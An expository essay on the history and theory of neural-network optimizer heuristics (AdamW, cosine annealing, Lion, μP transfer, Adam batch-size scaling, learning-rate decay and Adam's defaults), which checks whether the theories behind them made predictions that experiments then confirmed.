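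The numbers are invented, and in practice the search may be easier. Several paths might lead to the same rule, and a small experiment could rule out most of the endpoints. But you can't tell much about the length of the search from a short proof. The theorist who wrote it also knew that there was something to find, which may have been the most useful clue.

### Dating a heuristic

To find out what people knew and when, it helps to establish four dates separately:

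1. **First use.** The earliest record may be in code, a table of settings or an appendix, well before a paper about the heuristic.
2. **First stated reason.** This is the motive that the inventors gave at the time, whether or not it was correct.
3. **First theorem.** The search should include older work in other fields, because a result about linear equations may already imply the rule.
4. **The inventors' recollections.** These can reveal motives that never reached a paper, but memory tends to tidy up the story, so they need checking against older documents.

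Even if the theorem is older than the heuristic, the inventors may not have known about it. A citation in the first version of their paper is good evidence that they did. If the citation appears only in a later version, a reviewer or reader may have suggested it.

Dating each part of the heuristic separately works best, because the direction, functional form, scaling and constants often have different histories. The earliest version of a paper matters more than the published one, since authors may add a theoretical section during review. AdamW is a good example.

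### AdamW

With weight decay, a gradient descent step becomes

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − d)wₖ − α∇f(wₖ),

where d is the fraction by which each parameter shrinks. An older way to keep parameters small is L2 regularization, which adds the penalty (c/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The penalty contributes cw to the gradient, so gradient descent gives

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α(∇f(wₖ) + cwₖ) = (1 − αc)wₖ − α∇f(wₖ).

This is weight decay with d = αc. Because adding cw to the gradient was equivalent to weight decay for gradient descent, programmers implemented weight decay that way, and they kept doing so for Adam.

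But Adam divides each parameter's gradient, which now includes the penalty, by its typical recent size. If two parameters both equal 1 and have typical gradient sizes of 10 and 0.1, then with α = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the penalty shrinks the first by about 0.000001 per step and the second by about 0.0001. The parameter with the larger gradients shrinks a hundred times less. AdamW applies the decay separately, after the division, so both parameters shrink by the same fraction.

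*Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam* (Loshchilov and Hutter, November 2017) presented this change without a theorem. Loshchilov and Hutter arrived at it after trying Adam with a learning-rate schedule with restarts that they had invented for SGD. Adam performed worse with the schedule than SGD did, and they attributed this to the way Adam handled weight decay.

The evidence for AdamW was also experimental. On CIFAR-10, the original Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were about as good as its best without one. With a learning rate of 0.001 and runs of up to 1,800 passes through the data, AdamW reduced test error by about 15% relative to Adam.

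Schmidt summarizes the origin of AdamW as a "bug". Its inventors, Loshchilov and Hutter, took a similar view and called the standard implementation "dysfunctional". *AdamW and Super-convergence*, a July 2018 article on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, relayed the claim that every library seemed to have got weight decay in Adam wrong. But the inventors also wrote that the usual code implemented L2 regularization correctly, though L2 regularization turned out to be a worse choice for Adam.

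The theory came after AdamW. *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, July 2018) derived AdamW as a limiting case of a statistical method for tracking a moving target. The target is the best value of one parameter, which moves because the other parameters are changing. At each step, the method predicts where the target has gone, then corrects the prediction using the gradient. The correction is larger for parameters whose values are more uncertain, which leads to scaling like Adam's. The prediction includes a pull toward zero that keeps values from growing without limit. This pull acts directly on the parameter, without Adam's division, so it works as decoupled weight decay.

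Aitchison named AdamW in the abstract, so the derivation was an accommodation in the temporal sense. It does better by Worrall's standard, because the pull toward zero has a purpose other than reproducing AdamW and the same framework also produces SGD, so it isn't obvious that Aitchison needed AdamW to build it. But the pull matches AdamW only if it removes the same fraction from every parameter, an assumption the theorist has to choose. The derivation therefore gives the theory some support but doesn't show that someone who had never seen AdamW would have made this choice.

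In October 2018, Zhang, Wang and colleagues still called the reasons for weight decay's effect "poorly understood" in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, and proposed three mechanisms. Theorists have since related AdamW to other optimization methods, and a 2023 article on ICLR Blogposts reviews some of these motivations alongside the experiments. Several arguments now arrive at the same rule from different premises. AdamW may be a natural rule that many people would find, or theorists who already know the rule may be able to justify it from almost any premises.

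The reviews of the first version contain better evidence about recoverability. Loshchilov and Hutter submitted it to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, preserves the reviews. The senior reviewer objected that researchers were already "well aware" that weight decay and L2 regularization differ in methods like Adam. If so, experts knew the key mathematical fact but hadn't used it to develop AdamW.

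The same reviewer also cited an established principle that the choice of optimizer should stay separate from the choice of loss. This favours L2 regularization, because AdamW's decay corresponds to a different penalty for each parameter. So a theorist could work out mathematically that there were two rules to choose from, but experts' theoretical instincts favoured the one that performed worse. A system without machine-learning knowledge could probably rediscover the difference on paper, but it would have to run both versions to find out that AdamW was better.

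The 2017 paper contains one proper prediction, although no theory produced it. Loshchilov and Hutter noticed on CIFAR-10 that longer runs needed less weight decay, and found that dividing the decay by the square root of the number of training steps fit the pattern well. They then tried this rule on a reduced version of ImageNet, where one pass through the data takes 24 times as many steps. The rule implies that the decay factor should be about √24, or 4.9, times smaller, and in their experiment the unadjusted value was roughly five times too large. One reviewer complained that two datasets weren't enough, and Loshchilov and Hutter agreed that they hadn't shown the square root to be optimal. The ImageNet result is still use-novel evidence for their empirical rule, because they hadn't used that dataset to devise it.

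### Cosine annealing

The cosine schedule multiplies the initial learning rate by

½ + ½cos(πt/T),

where t is the time since the start of the run and T is its planned length. The multiplier falls from 1 to 0.5 at the halfway point and reaches 0 at the end.

Schmidt attributes the schedule in one place to circumnutations, the spiralling movements that plant roots make as they grow, and in another says it was motivated by algorithms from discrete optimization, where variables can take only separate values. *SGDR* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016) gives a reason closer to the second. Its abstract begins with restarts in gradient-free optimization, where they help with functions that have many local minima, and in accelerated gradient methods, where they help with ill-conditioned functions. Loshchilov and Hutter wanted restarts for SGD so that a run would have a good model available whenever somebody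 stopped it.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since plant roots could have suggested the curve and restart methods could have suggested its purpose. But the abstract contains only the restart motive, so the plant-root story counts as a recollection until an earlier document confirms it.

Neither account explains the way most people use the schedule today. In the original method, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve, then restarts by jumping back up and beginning another, usually longer, descent. The stated reason for the method was about the restarts, but practitioners soon dropped them and kept only the curve. By 2017, Xavier Gastaldi had trained an image network for 1,800 passes over the data along a single cosine with no restarts, reaching an error of 2.86% on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. In the first AdamW paper, Loshchilov and Hutter justified cosine annealing by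 saying it gave better results than a fixed learning rate.

There is also an older theorem to consider. For a quadratic loss with curvatures between μ and L, Chebyshev step sizes give the best guarantee for a run of T steps:

αₖ = 2 / (L + μ − (L − μ)cos(π(2k − 1)/(2T))).

Numerical analysts knew about Chebyshev step sizes decades before cosine annealing. Schmidt notes a similarity between the two. The Chebyshev formula uses half a cosine wave and a planned run length, and its learning rate falls from about 1/μ to about 1/L. Could somebody have derived the cosine schedule from it?

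That looks unlikely when you put in numbers. The cosine is in the denominator, so the reciprocal of the learning rate follows a cosine. With μ = 1 and L = 100, the learning rate starts near 1 and falls to about 0.02 by the halfway point, where the cosine schedule would still be at 0.5.

The theorem doesn't require the learning rate to fall. On a quadratic, each step multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − αₖλ, so the final error is the same whatever order the steps are taken in. The order matters only because of rounding errors, and Schmidt says that the steps have to be rearranged to keep the calculation stable. Somebody who knew the Chebyshev formula might think of varying the learning rate over a run of fixed length, and gradient noise near the minimum would then be a reason to lower it. Neither argument leads to the particular curve that practitioners use.

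### Lion

Lion's update rule came mostly from an automated search, so there is little human intention to reconstruct. Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google described the search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They represented optimizers as short programs, started from AdamW, and let an evolutionary search change the code and keep the versions that trained small networks best. They then simplified the winning program by hand. Each Lion step moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of an average of past and current gradients, and also applies decoupled weight decay.

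The theorem followed later the same year. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, Lizhang Chen and colleagues used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can't increase as an algorithm runs, to show that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping every parameter between −1/d and 1/d. Here d is the weight decay coefficient, which Lion multiplies by the learning rate.

A short calculation explains the range. For one parameter, the update is

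wₖ₊₁ = (1 − αd)wₖ − αs,

where s is 1 or −1. If αd is below 1 and |wₖ| is at most 1/d, then |wₖ₊₁| is at most (1 − αd)/d + α, which equals 1/d. A parameter that starts inside the range can never leave it, and one that starts outside moves closer at every step. With d = 0.1, for example, the limits are −10 and 10.

Search clearly found Lion's update rule before theorists explained it. Whether theory could have led to Lion is less certain, because some of its parts were already known. Researchers had analyzed SGD with sign-based steps in 2018, and decoupled weight decay came from AdamW. Lion is unusual in averaging gradients with one constant (0.9) to choose its step and another (0.99) to update its memory. The Lyapunov analysis allows a range of values for these constants and also covers a family of algorithms that replace the sign with other functions. By the grading used for theorems, it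 permits Lion and many related algorithms that nobody uses.

Unlike human inventors, a program search also leaves a record of its starting program, its building blocks and the number of candidates it tried. Readers can use this record to estimate how much trial and error went into the rule, though the people who chose the building blocks already knew what successful optimizers looked like.

### Whether reviewers reward added theory

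If a heuristic is easier to publish with a theory attached, the published literature will make more heuristics look derived from theory than really were. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt raised this kind of concern in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They complained that papers mixed explanation with speculation, citing internal covariate shift as a conjecture that later papers repeated as fact. They also criticized theorems that make an experimental paper look deeper without supporting its main claim, which Steinhardt admitted to having done himself. Their essay shows that two researchers in the field thought the problem was widespread in 2018, but it doesn't measure how common the problem was, and reviewing has changed since then.

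Schmidt writes in his slides that AdamW was rejected three times, "until we found the theoretical motivation". He puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't name the speaker. The ICLR 2018 reviews partly support this. The three reviewers scored the paper 7, 4 and 8 out of 10, and the senior reviewer rejected it. One reason was that the paper dismissed the usual justification for weight decay without offering "an alternative justification".

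The senior reviewer also thought the presentation was misleading, and the reviewer who gave it a 4 wanted results with learning-rate schedules other than the cosine. Another reviewer liked the paper partly because it was empirical, and ended the review by expressing support for this kind of work at scientific conferences.

In the 2019 version, renamed *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter added three propositions and a section on Bayesian filtering. One proposition proves the known equivalence for SGD, and another proves that it fails for adaptive methods. The third describes AdamW's decay as a modified L2 penalty, but only if Adam's scaling stays fixed during training, which it doesn't. They gave Aitchison full credit for the filtering theory, which he worked out after they posted their first version, so "we found" overstates their role.

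The new version also contained more experimental evidence. AdamW performed better both with a constant learning rate and with one that drops in steps. Other groups had started to use the method, including the OpenAI researchers who trained the first GPT model. In one comparison on brain recordings, a team using a ResNet got 72.04% accuracy with AdamW and 61.34% with Adam at the same settings.

The final assessment also cited independent confirmations, so the acceptance can't be credited to theory alone. Still, AdamW's reviewers did ask for a justification, and its authors supplied one they hadn't had when they invented the method. This is only one paper, chosen because it became famous, so it can't establish what reviewers usually reward. Theory can also follow a method without a reviewer asking for it. Shulgin writes in 2026 that the success of optimization methods "often precedes their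 theoretical understanding".

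## Testing the theory on results it was not built to explain

A theory built to explain one heuristic usually also predicts what will happen in settings that nobody has tried. If you calculate one of these predictions as a number and an experiment then gives that number, it matters much less how the theory came about. Simon and colleagues require their proposed learning mechanics to make unambiguous quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can check.

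To run the test, you write down in advance which quantity you will measure, what value the theory predicts, and what value would count against it. You have to estimate the theory's free constants from other data. You also have to tune the rival method as much as the new one.

Three theories about the learning rate have passed this kind of test at least in part.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

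Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the exponents of the maximal update parametrization (μP) in 2021 to keep an infinitely wide network learning new internal features, not to copy settings between networks. But if training approaches a well-behaved limit as networks get wider, the best learning rate, corrected for width, should approach a limit too. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues extended the exponents from SGD to Adam and tested this prediction.

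The rule for hidden layers under Adam takes only a few lines to derive. A hidden unit i adds up n inputs,

zᵢ = Wᵢ₁h₁ + Wᵢ₂h₂ + … + Wᵢₙhₙ,

where n is the width. For one training example, the gradient with respect to Wᵢⱼ is δᵢhⱼ, where δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so on the first step every weight moves by about the learning rate α, however large or small its gradient:

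ΔWᵢⱼ ≈ −α · sign(δᵢhⱼ).

Each weight's contribution to the change in zᵢ is then ΔWᵢⱼhⱼ ≈ −α · sign(δᵢ)|hⱼ|. All n contributions have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and zᵢ moves by about αn times the average |hⱼ|. α therefore has to shrink as 1/n for that movement to stay the same at every width.

With inputs of average size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step moves zᵢ by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096. The larger change is about four times the initial size of zᵢ, which is around 1. Dividing the learning rate by 16 at width 4,096 reduces the change to about 0.26.

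Other layers and optimizers need different exponents:

| Weights | Learning rate under SGD | Learning rate under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer and biases | proportional to n | constant |
| Hidden layers | constant | proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

The hidden layers' learning rate stays constant under SGD because μP starts the output weights so small that the hidden gradients shrink as 1/n. μP also changes a transformer's attention layers, which compare pairs of vectors of length d by taking their dot product. Designers normally divide the dot product by √d, which is right for unrelated vectors, but training makes the vectors correlated, so μP divides by d.

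Small experiments supported the predictions. In a simple image classifier with conventional settings, the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate at width 128 was also best at width 8,192. Yang and colleagues also tuned a translation model with 4 million parameters and copied its settings to a version with 40 million. Training diverged with conventional scaling, but with μP the median translation score was 35.33, compared with 35.00 when they used the same amount of computation to tune the large model directly.

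The largest test involved a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, searched for good settings on this small model, and used them on the full one without further tuning. The search used 7% as much computation as the main training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, while a rerun with GPT-3's original settings reached 2.03. On the benchmarks they used, the large model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, which is about twice its size.

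Yang and colleagues report two flaws in this comparison. They mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions in the rerun. The μP model also kept diverging because of numerical problems, so they trained it at higher numerical precision than the rerun. These differences may account for some of the gap between 1.98 and 2.03. The test does show that settings from a model 168 times smaller worked on the large one, as the theory predicted.

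### What the derivation of μP leaves out

μP's transfer result now has better evidence than its explanation. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, trained GPT-style models at widths from 128 to 2,048 and found that transfer depended on warmup, which the derivation doesn't contain. When warmup took up 1–5% of the run, training was unstable and the curves of loss against learning rate were too noisy to extrapolate. At 10% the curves became noticeably smoother and the best rates lined up better across widths. They used 20% in their main experiments.

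Warmup may not be necessary in every network. Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed fairly stable in two-layer transformers trained at a constant rate, whereas Kalra and Barkeshli's transformers had twelve layers. But a system that has lost its machine-learning knowledge might derive μP correctly, test it on a deep transformer without warmup, get only noisy results, and discard a good theory.

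Kalra and Barkeshli also asked which parts of μP do the work. Their conventional setup already shrinks every learning rate as 1/n, as the hidden layers need, and it differs from μP in four ways:

- the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector;
- the learning rate of the normalization layers;
- the starting size of the output weights;
- the divisor in attention.

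In tests of all 16 combinations, changing only the embedding layer's learning rate made the conventional setup about as good as μP on all three measures: how well a simple formula predicted the loss, how much a small error in the learning rate hurt larger networks, and how low the loss could go. Lowering the embedding layer's learning rate in μP brought the instabilities back.

The derivation gives no reason to shrink the embedding layer's learning rate as width grows, because that layer looks up one vector per token instead of summing over n inputs. If the rate is reduced in proportion to width anyway, it becomes 16 times too small between widths 128 and 2,048. An embedding layer that learns too slowly makes the whole run unstable as well as slow.

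This result counts against Yang and colleagues' argument that μP is the *only* parametrization that allows transfer across width, but it doesn't refute μP itself. The constant embedding rate is part of μP, and both setups use the 1/n rule for hidden layers, so the comparison doesn't test that rule. The evidence comes from a single dataset and one random seed per setting, with models of up to about a billion parameters.

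The derivation's premises are less well supported. The derivation assumes that the terms in the sum keep lining up as they did in the calculation for one example. If their signs were random, the sum would grow only as √n, and the learning rate would have to shrink as 1/√n. Between widths 256 and 4,096, that means dividing it by 4 instead of 16. Kalra and Barkeshli cite measurements by Katie Everett and colleagues in which the terms never lined up fully, even late in training. Everett's group also relaxed part of the assumption and still saw transfer.

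The derivation also holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows. In practice, developers train larger models on more data. If the amount of data per parameter is fixed, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the width. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained this way with μP's usual weight decay, the best learning rate decreased as the width increased.

*Weight decay may matter more than μP for learning rate transfer in practice* (Atli Kosson and colleagues, 2025) argues that weight decay stabilizes feature learning and is central to transfer. Kalra and Barkeshli only partly agree. Weight decay made the loss more predictable in their experiments, but their most stable setups transferred well without it, and adding it didn't fix the least stable ones. This disagreement is about why μP works, so it doesn't cast doubt on the successful transfers.

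### Changing the batch size under Adam

The second case starts from a stochastic differential equation, which describes a path with a steady drift and continual random fluctuations. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived such equations for Adam and its predecessor RMSprop in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. They wanted to find out how to adjust Adam's settings when the batch size changes so that training follows statistically the same path.

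A simple case contains the main idea. Assume that noise dominates, so the typical size of a minibatch gradient is about σ/√B, with σ² again the variance across single examples and B the batch size. Adam divides the gradient g by this size, so one step is about −αg√B/σ. After N examples, which take N/B steps, the average movement is about

αN∇f/(σ√B),

and the variance of the position is about

α²N/B.

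Both expressions depend on α and B only through the ratio α/√B, so neither changes if you multiply the batch size by κ and the learning rate by √κ. SGD doesn't divide by the noise, so its average movement is αN∇f/B, which stays the same only if the learning rate grows in proportion to B, as in the linear scaling rule.

Adam's running averages of past gradients and past squared gradients, which use constants β₁ and β₂, need adjusting too. An average with constant β reaches back about 1/(1 − β) steps. When each step uses κ times as many examples, the average should reach back 1/κ as many steps, so 1 − β has to grow by a factor of κ.

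For a batch four times as large, the rule gives:

- a learning rate twice as large;
- β₁ = 1 − 4(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 instead of 0.9;
- β₂ = 1 − 4(1 − 0.999) = 0.996 instead of 0.999;
- half the usual ε, a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The average of past gradients then reaches back about 2.5 steps instead of 10. The rule can't be extended much further from these starting values, because a tenfold increase in batch size makes β₁ zero and any larger increase makes it negative.

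Only part of this was a prediction, because the learning-rate rule was already in use. Developers of LAMB, a variant of Adam, had found a square-root rule by experiment in 2020, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) traces the rule for Adam to observations from training BERT. The derivation's new content was mostly the rules for the other three settings and the claim that all four should change together.

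Malladi and colleagues tested the full rule on image networks and language models. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch from 256 to 8,192 changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In larger experiments, the small-batch and large-batch models differed by at most 1.5 points of accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on language. Malladi and colleagues also tested the approximation itself, not just the final accuracy, by increasing the noise and shrinking the steps to simulate the differential equation more closely. The resulting runs stayed near those of ordinary Adam.

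### How the square-root rule has fared since

Researchers still use the rule, but often only in part. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a method that doubles the batch during training and multiplies the learning rate by √2 each time. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) scales the learning rate in the same way but leaves β₁ alone, and raises β₂ to the power κ instead of using the rule's formula. For a fourfold batch and a β₂ of 0.999, both versions give about 0.996, but the power can never become negative.

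The most damaging result comes from *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), which reports a search over settings for a 30-million-parameter model. The square-root rule calls for a learning rate 32 times larger at a batch size of 1,024 than at 1, but the best rate rose only about threefold. The rule would also change β₁ drastically, yet the usual value of 0.9 worked well at every batch size. The prediction about β₂ held up better, since keeping it fixed hurt training with small batches.

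*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares 216 candidate rules in its language-model experiments. Each rule keeps each of six settings constant or increases it with the batch size, with up to three options per setting. The best rule for language models changed with the target batch size and differed from the best rule for images. So even if theorists fixed the square-root rule for one task, it would be hard to defend as a general law.

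*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects to the theorem itself because the rule for RMSprop preserves the differential equation but changes where the path starts. The equation tracks the average squared gradient divided by the noise variance. A larger batch has less noise, so the same initial average gives a different starting point. The paper proposes deriving scaling rules from something people care about, such as a bound on the expected loss.

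Together, these results support the square-root rule as a first guess for moderate changes in batch size, but not for a thousandfold change.

### Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training

In the third case, practitioners had been lowering the learning rate during training for many years before the theory, so a theory that favoured the practice hardly predicted anything new. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) restates the classical result that SGD converges in expectation under diminishing learning rates. That result permits decay but gives very little guidance on how to do it.

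In *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, Aaron Defazio and colleagues (2023) used convex theory to analyze the last point of a run, which is the one practitioners keep. Older proofs often bounded an average over all points instead. For the worst-case convex loss, they found that the best schedule lowers the learning rate in a straight line to zero. They then compared schedules on ten deep-learning problems and several language models, and linear decay did better overall than the usual defaults, including cosine decay.

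Fabian Schaipp and colleagues (2025) compared a bound of this kind with real training in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training*. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the minimum, G a limit on the size of the gradient, and α₁, …, α_T the learning rates. Write Aₖ for the sum of the learning rates from step k to the end, and Qₖ for the sum of their squares. On average, the final gap to the minimum is at most

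(D² + G²Q₁)/(2A₁) + (G²/2) · Σₖ αₖQₖ/(AₖAₖ₊₁),

where the sum over k runs from 1 to T − 1.

The first term bounds a weighted average of the loss over the run. The second term bounds the extra loss from keeping only the last point. With a constant learning rate, this term contains the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which keeps growing slowly with the number of steps. Lowering the learning rate to zero removes nearly all of that growth.

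Nobody knows D or G for a neural network, but they cancel when you compare schedules. The table gives the formula's results for four schedules over a run of 10,000 steps, each with the peak learning rate that minimizes its bound.

| Schedule | Best peak rate, relative to linear | Bound, relative to linear |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.30 | 1.64 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 20% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
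| Cosine | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Linear decay | 1 | 1 |

These claims imply that someone who has tuned a cosine run and wants to switch to a constant learning rate with a short final decay should roughly halve the peak rate. The final decay should recover most of the benefit of a full linear schedule, so waiting to decide when to stop should do little harm.

For the schedule with a 20% decay, the bound falls by about 1.0 (in units of DG/√T) between steps 4,000 and 8,000, then by about 1.8 in the last 2,000 steps. Loss curves from language models show the same slow decline followed by a sudden drop once the decay begins. Schaipp and colleagues found this similarity across schedules and used it to make new choices.

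One of those choices was how to extend a run. Suppose you have trained for T steps at the constant learning rate that suits a T-step run with a 20% decay, and before decaying you decide to continue to 2T. If the extended run decays over its last fifth, the formula gives the lowest bound when you cut the learning rate to about 0.43 of its old value before continuing. This bound is about 11% smaller than if you kept the old rate until the decay. Another choice was how to carry a tuned learning rate from one schedule to another, as in the table. Schaipp and colleagues tried both on Llama-style language models with 124 million and 210 million parameters and report noticeable improvements.

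By the logical checks, this theory shouldn't work for neural networks, so its grade there is "does not apply". The bound requires a convex loss, and Tran and colleagues found by measurement that the weaker inequality behind such proofs failed on GPT-2. The successful choices are good evidence that the formula describes how schedules behave, but they don't make its premises true, and it is still unexplained why the formula carries over to nonconvex losses.

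This is encouraging for someone trying to rediscover training rules from mathematics. The formula needs only convex analysis, so a system with that background could derive it, use it to rank schedules, and test the ranking with a few small experiments. As with μP and the square-root rule, the system would still have to find the first good learning rate by trial.

### Failed predictions and empty ones

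A prediction fails when the theory gave a value in advance and a fair experiment gives a clearly different one. The square-root rule predicted a 32-fold increase, but the measured increase was about threefold, so the rule failed for that model and that range. In an earlier example, from 2017, a simple analysis by Elad Hoffer and colleagues suggested that the learning rate of SGD should grow with the square root of the batch size, whereas experiments had favoured the linear rule. The theorists had to change their analysis, and a differential equation later gave the linear rule. Because that rule was already known from experiments, the second derivation's agreement with it was not new evidence.

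Empty predictions are harder to spot because no result could contradict them. Malladi and colleagues prove that runs with the original and rescaled settings differ by at most C(1 + κ)α² on suitable measures, where α is the original learning rate. But C is an unspecified constant, so a gap of any size in a single experiment is compatible with the theorem. The experiments could have contradicted only their scaling rule, which gives definite numbers.

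A fitted curve can also be mistaken for a prediction. If you measure the best learning rate at several widths and fit a formula to the results, you can always redefine the learning rate so that its best value looks roughly constant across those widths. Kalra and Barkeshli raise this problem, which is why they measure how reliably a setup extrapolates. Agreement within the fitted range shows only that the fit was good. Testing the formula at a larger width, without changing it, checks its predictions because the results could contradict it.

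Agreement also tells you little when a rival theory makes the same prediction. Both of Kalra and Barkeshli's setups shrink the hidden learning rate as 1/n, so good transfer in either one isn't evidence for it over the other. To separate a 1/n rule from a 1/√n rule, you would compare them at widths far enough apart for their learning rates to differ clearly. From width 256 to 4,096, for example, the 1/n rule cuts the rate by a factor of 16 and the 1/√n rule by a factor of 4.

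When a prediction fails, its defenders may fairly reply that a premise didn't hold, but that reply has to be testable too. For example, the square-root rule assumes that noise dominates, and a large enough batch has little noise left. If this explains the failure, the best learning rate should follow the square root of the batch size at small batch sizes and level off only at large ones. If the rate rises more slowly than the square root from the first doubling, where the noise is strongest, a lack of noise doesn't explain the failure.

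## Applying the tests to Adam's update rule and default settings

Adam grew out of two earlier methods, only one of which came with a theorem. AdaGrad, from 2011, divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, so a parameter with rare or small gradients takes relatively large steps. Its inventors proved a guarantee for convex losses. But the sum keeps growing, and *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) explains that on neural networks this makes the steps too small too early. RMSprop, which Geoffrey Hinton presented in a lecture in 2012 and never published as a paper, replaces the sum with a moving average that gives old gradients less and less weight. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) set out to combine the strengths of both methods, and added momentum and a correction for the first steps.

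### The update in full

For each parameter, Adam keeps a moving average m of the gradients g and another, v, of their squares. Both start at zero. At step k, Adam computes

mₖ = β₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₖ,

vₖ = β₂vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²,

m̂ₖ = mₖ/(1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂ₖ = vₖ/(1 − β₂ᵏ),

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αm̂ₖ/(√v̂ₖ + ε).

Kingma and Ba recommend α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, and call them "good default settings for the tested machine learning problems". That claim covers only the problems they tested, and they don't derive any of the four numbers. Hinton had already suggested the same learning rate for RMSprop, along with a decay rate of 0.9 for the average of squared gradients, according to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016). Adam's decay rate of 0.999 makes that average reach back about 1,000 steps instead of 10.

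*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) traces the default betas to a grid search. The original Adam paper includes a grid search in which Kingma and Ba trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data, with β₁ at 0 and 0.9, β₂ at 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1.

The square root has better support. If you change the units of the loss so that every gradient is 100 times larger, m̂ and √v̂ both become 100 times larger and the step stays the same, apart from the effect of ε. If Adam divided by v̂ itself, the step would become 100 times smaller. So if Adam is to divide m̂ by some power of v̂, and the step mustn't depend on the units, the power has to be one half.

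This argument doesn't explain why Adam averages squares in the first place. In the same paper, Kingma and Ba replace the squares with pth powers, take the pth root, and let p go to infinity. The result, AdaMax, divides by a decaying maximum of past gradient sizes and is equally unaffected by the gradient's units. Another theory, natural gradient descent, suggests dividing by something like v̂ instead of its square root. Kingma and Ba describe using the square root as more conservative.

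### Bias correction

The division by 1 − β₂ᵏ is the part of Adam with the cleanest derivation. Written out, the moving average is

vₖ = (1 − β₂)(gₖ² + β₂gₖ₋₁² + … + β₂ᵏ⁻¹g₁²).

The weights add up to 1 − β₂ᵏ instead of 1, because the average started at zero. If the expected squared gradient stays the same over these steps, the expected value of vₖ is the expected squared gradient multiplied by this factor, so dividing by it removes the bias. The same argument works for m.

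At step 1, v₁ = (1 − β₂)g₁², so bias correction gives v̂₁ = g₁² and, by the same reasoning, m̂₁ = g₁. Ignoring ε, the first step is αg₁/|g₁|, so its size equals the learning rate α, as the derivation of μP assumed. Without the correction, the default betas would give a first step of 0.1α/√0.001, or about 3.2α. If the gradient then stayed constant, the steps would grow to about 6.6α by step 12 before slowly shrinking back to α.

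Given a moving average that starts at zero, the bias correction follows from the theory with no free constant. Someone who knew statistics but had never heard of Adam could derive it in an afternoon. The theory also led Kingma and Ba to expect the correction to matter most when β₂ is close to 1, and in their grid search those were the runs that became unstable without it, especially in the first few passes through the data.

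The correction removes the bias in v̂ but not its noise. After one step v̂ depends on a single gradient, which is one reason people give for using warmup. The correction also fades as k grows, so it can't help a parameter whose gradient becomes nonzero after thousands of steps at zero. That parameter's m and v are back near zero, and its next step is 3.2α. If the new gradient stays constant, the steps grow to 6.6α, as they would at the start of an uncorrected run, which exceeds the upper limit of 3.2α that Kingma and Ba give.

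### What the original theorem allows

Kingma and Ba proved their theorem for online learning, where the loss can change at every step. Let fₖ be the loss at step k and w* the best fixed choice of parameters in hindsight. The regret after T steps is

R(T) = [f₁(w₁) − f₁(w*)] + … + [f_T(w_T) − f_T(w*)].

The theorem claims that R(T) grows no faster than √T, so the average regret R(T)/T shrinks to zero. It assumes convex losses, bounded gradients and parameters that stay within a bounded region. The learning rate must fall as α/√k, and β₁ must decay toward zero. The only condition on the starting betas is

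β₁²/√β₂ < 1.

The defaults give 0.81, so they pass. But β₁ = 0.5 with β₂ = 0.9 gives 0.26 and also passes. If β₁ is 0.9, any β₂ above 0.6561 passes. The theorem is therefore clearly permissive.

Choosing the betas that minimize the bound would give a worse optimizer. Every term in the bound that contains β₁ grows with β₁, so for a given sequence of gradients the bound is smallest when β₁ is zero. That setting removes momentum and turns Adam into RMSprop, but Reddi and colleagues note that momentum seems to help a lot in deep learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, cite a comparison in which RMSprop did at least 20% worse than Adam.

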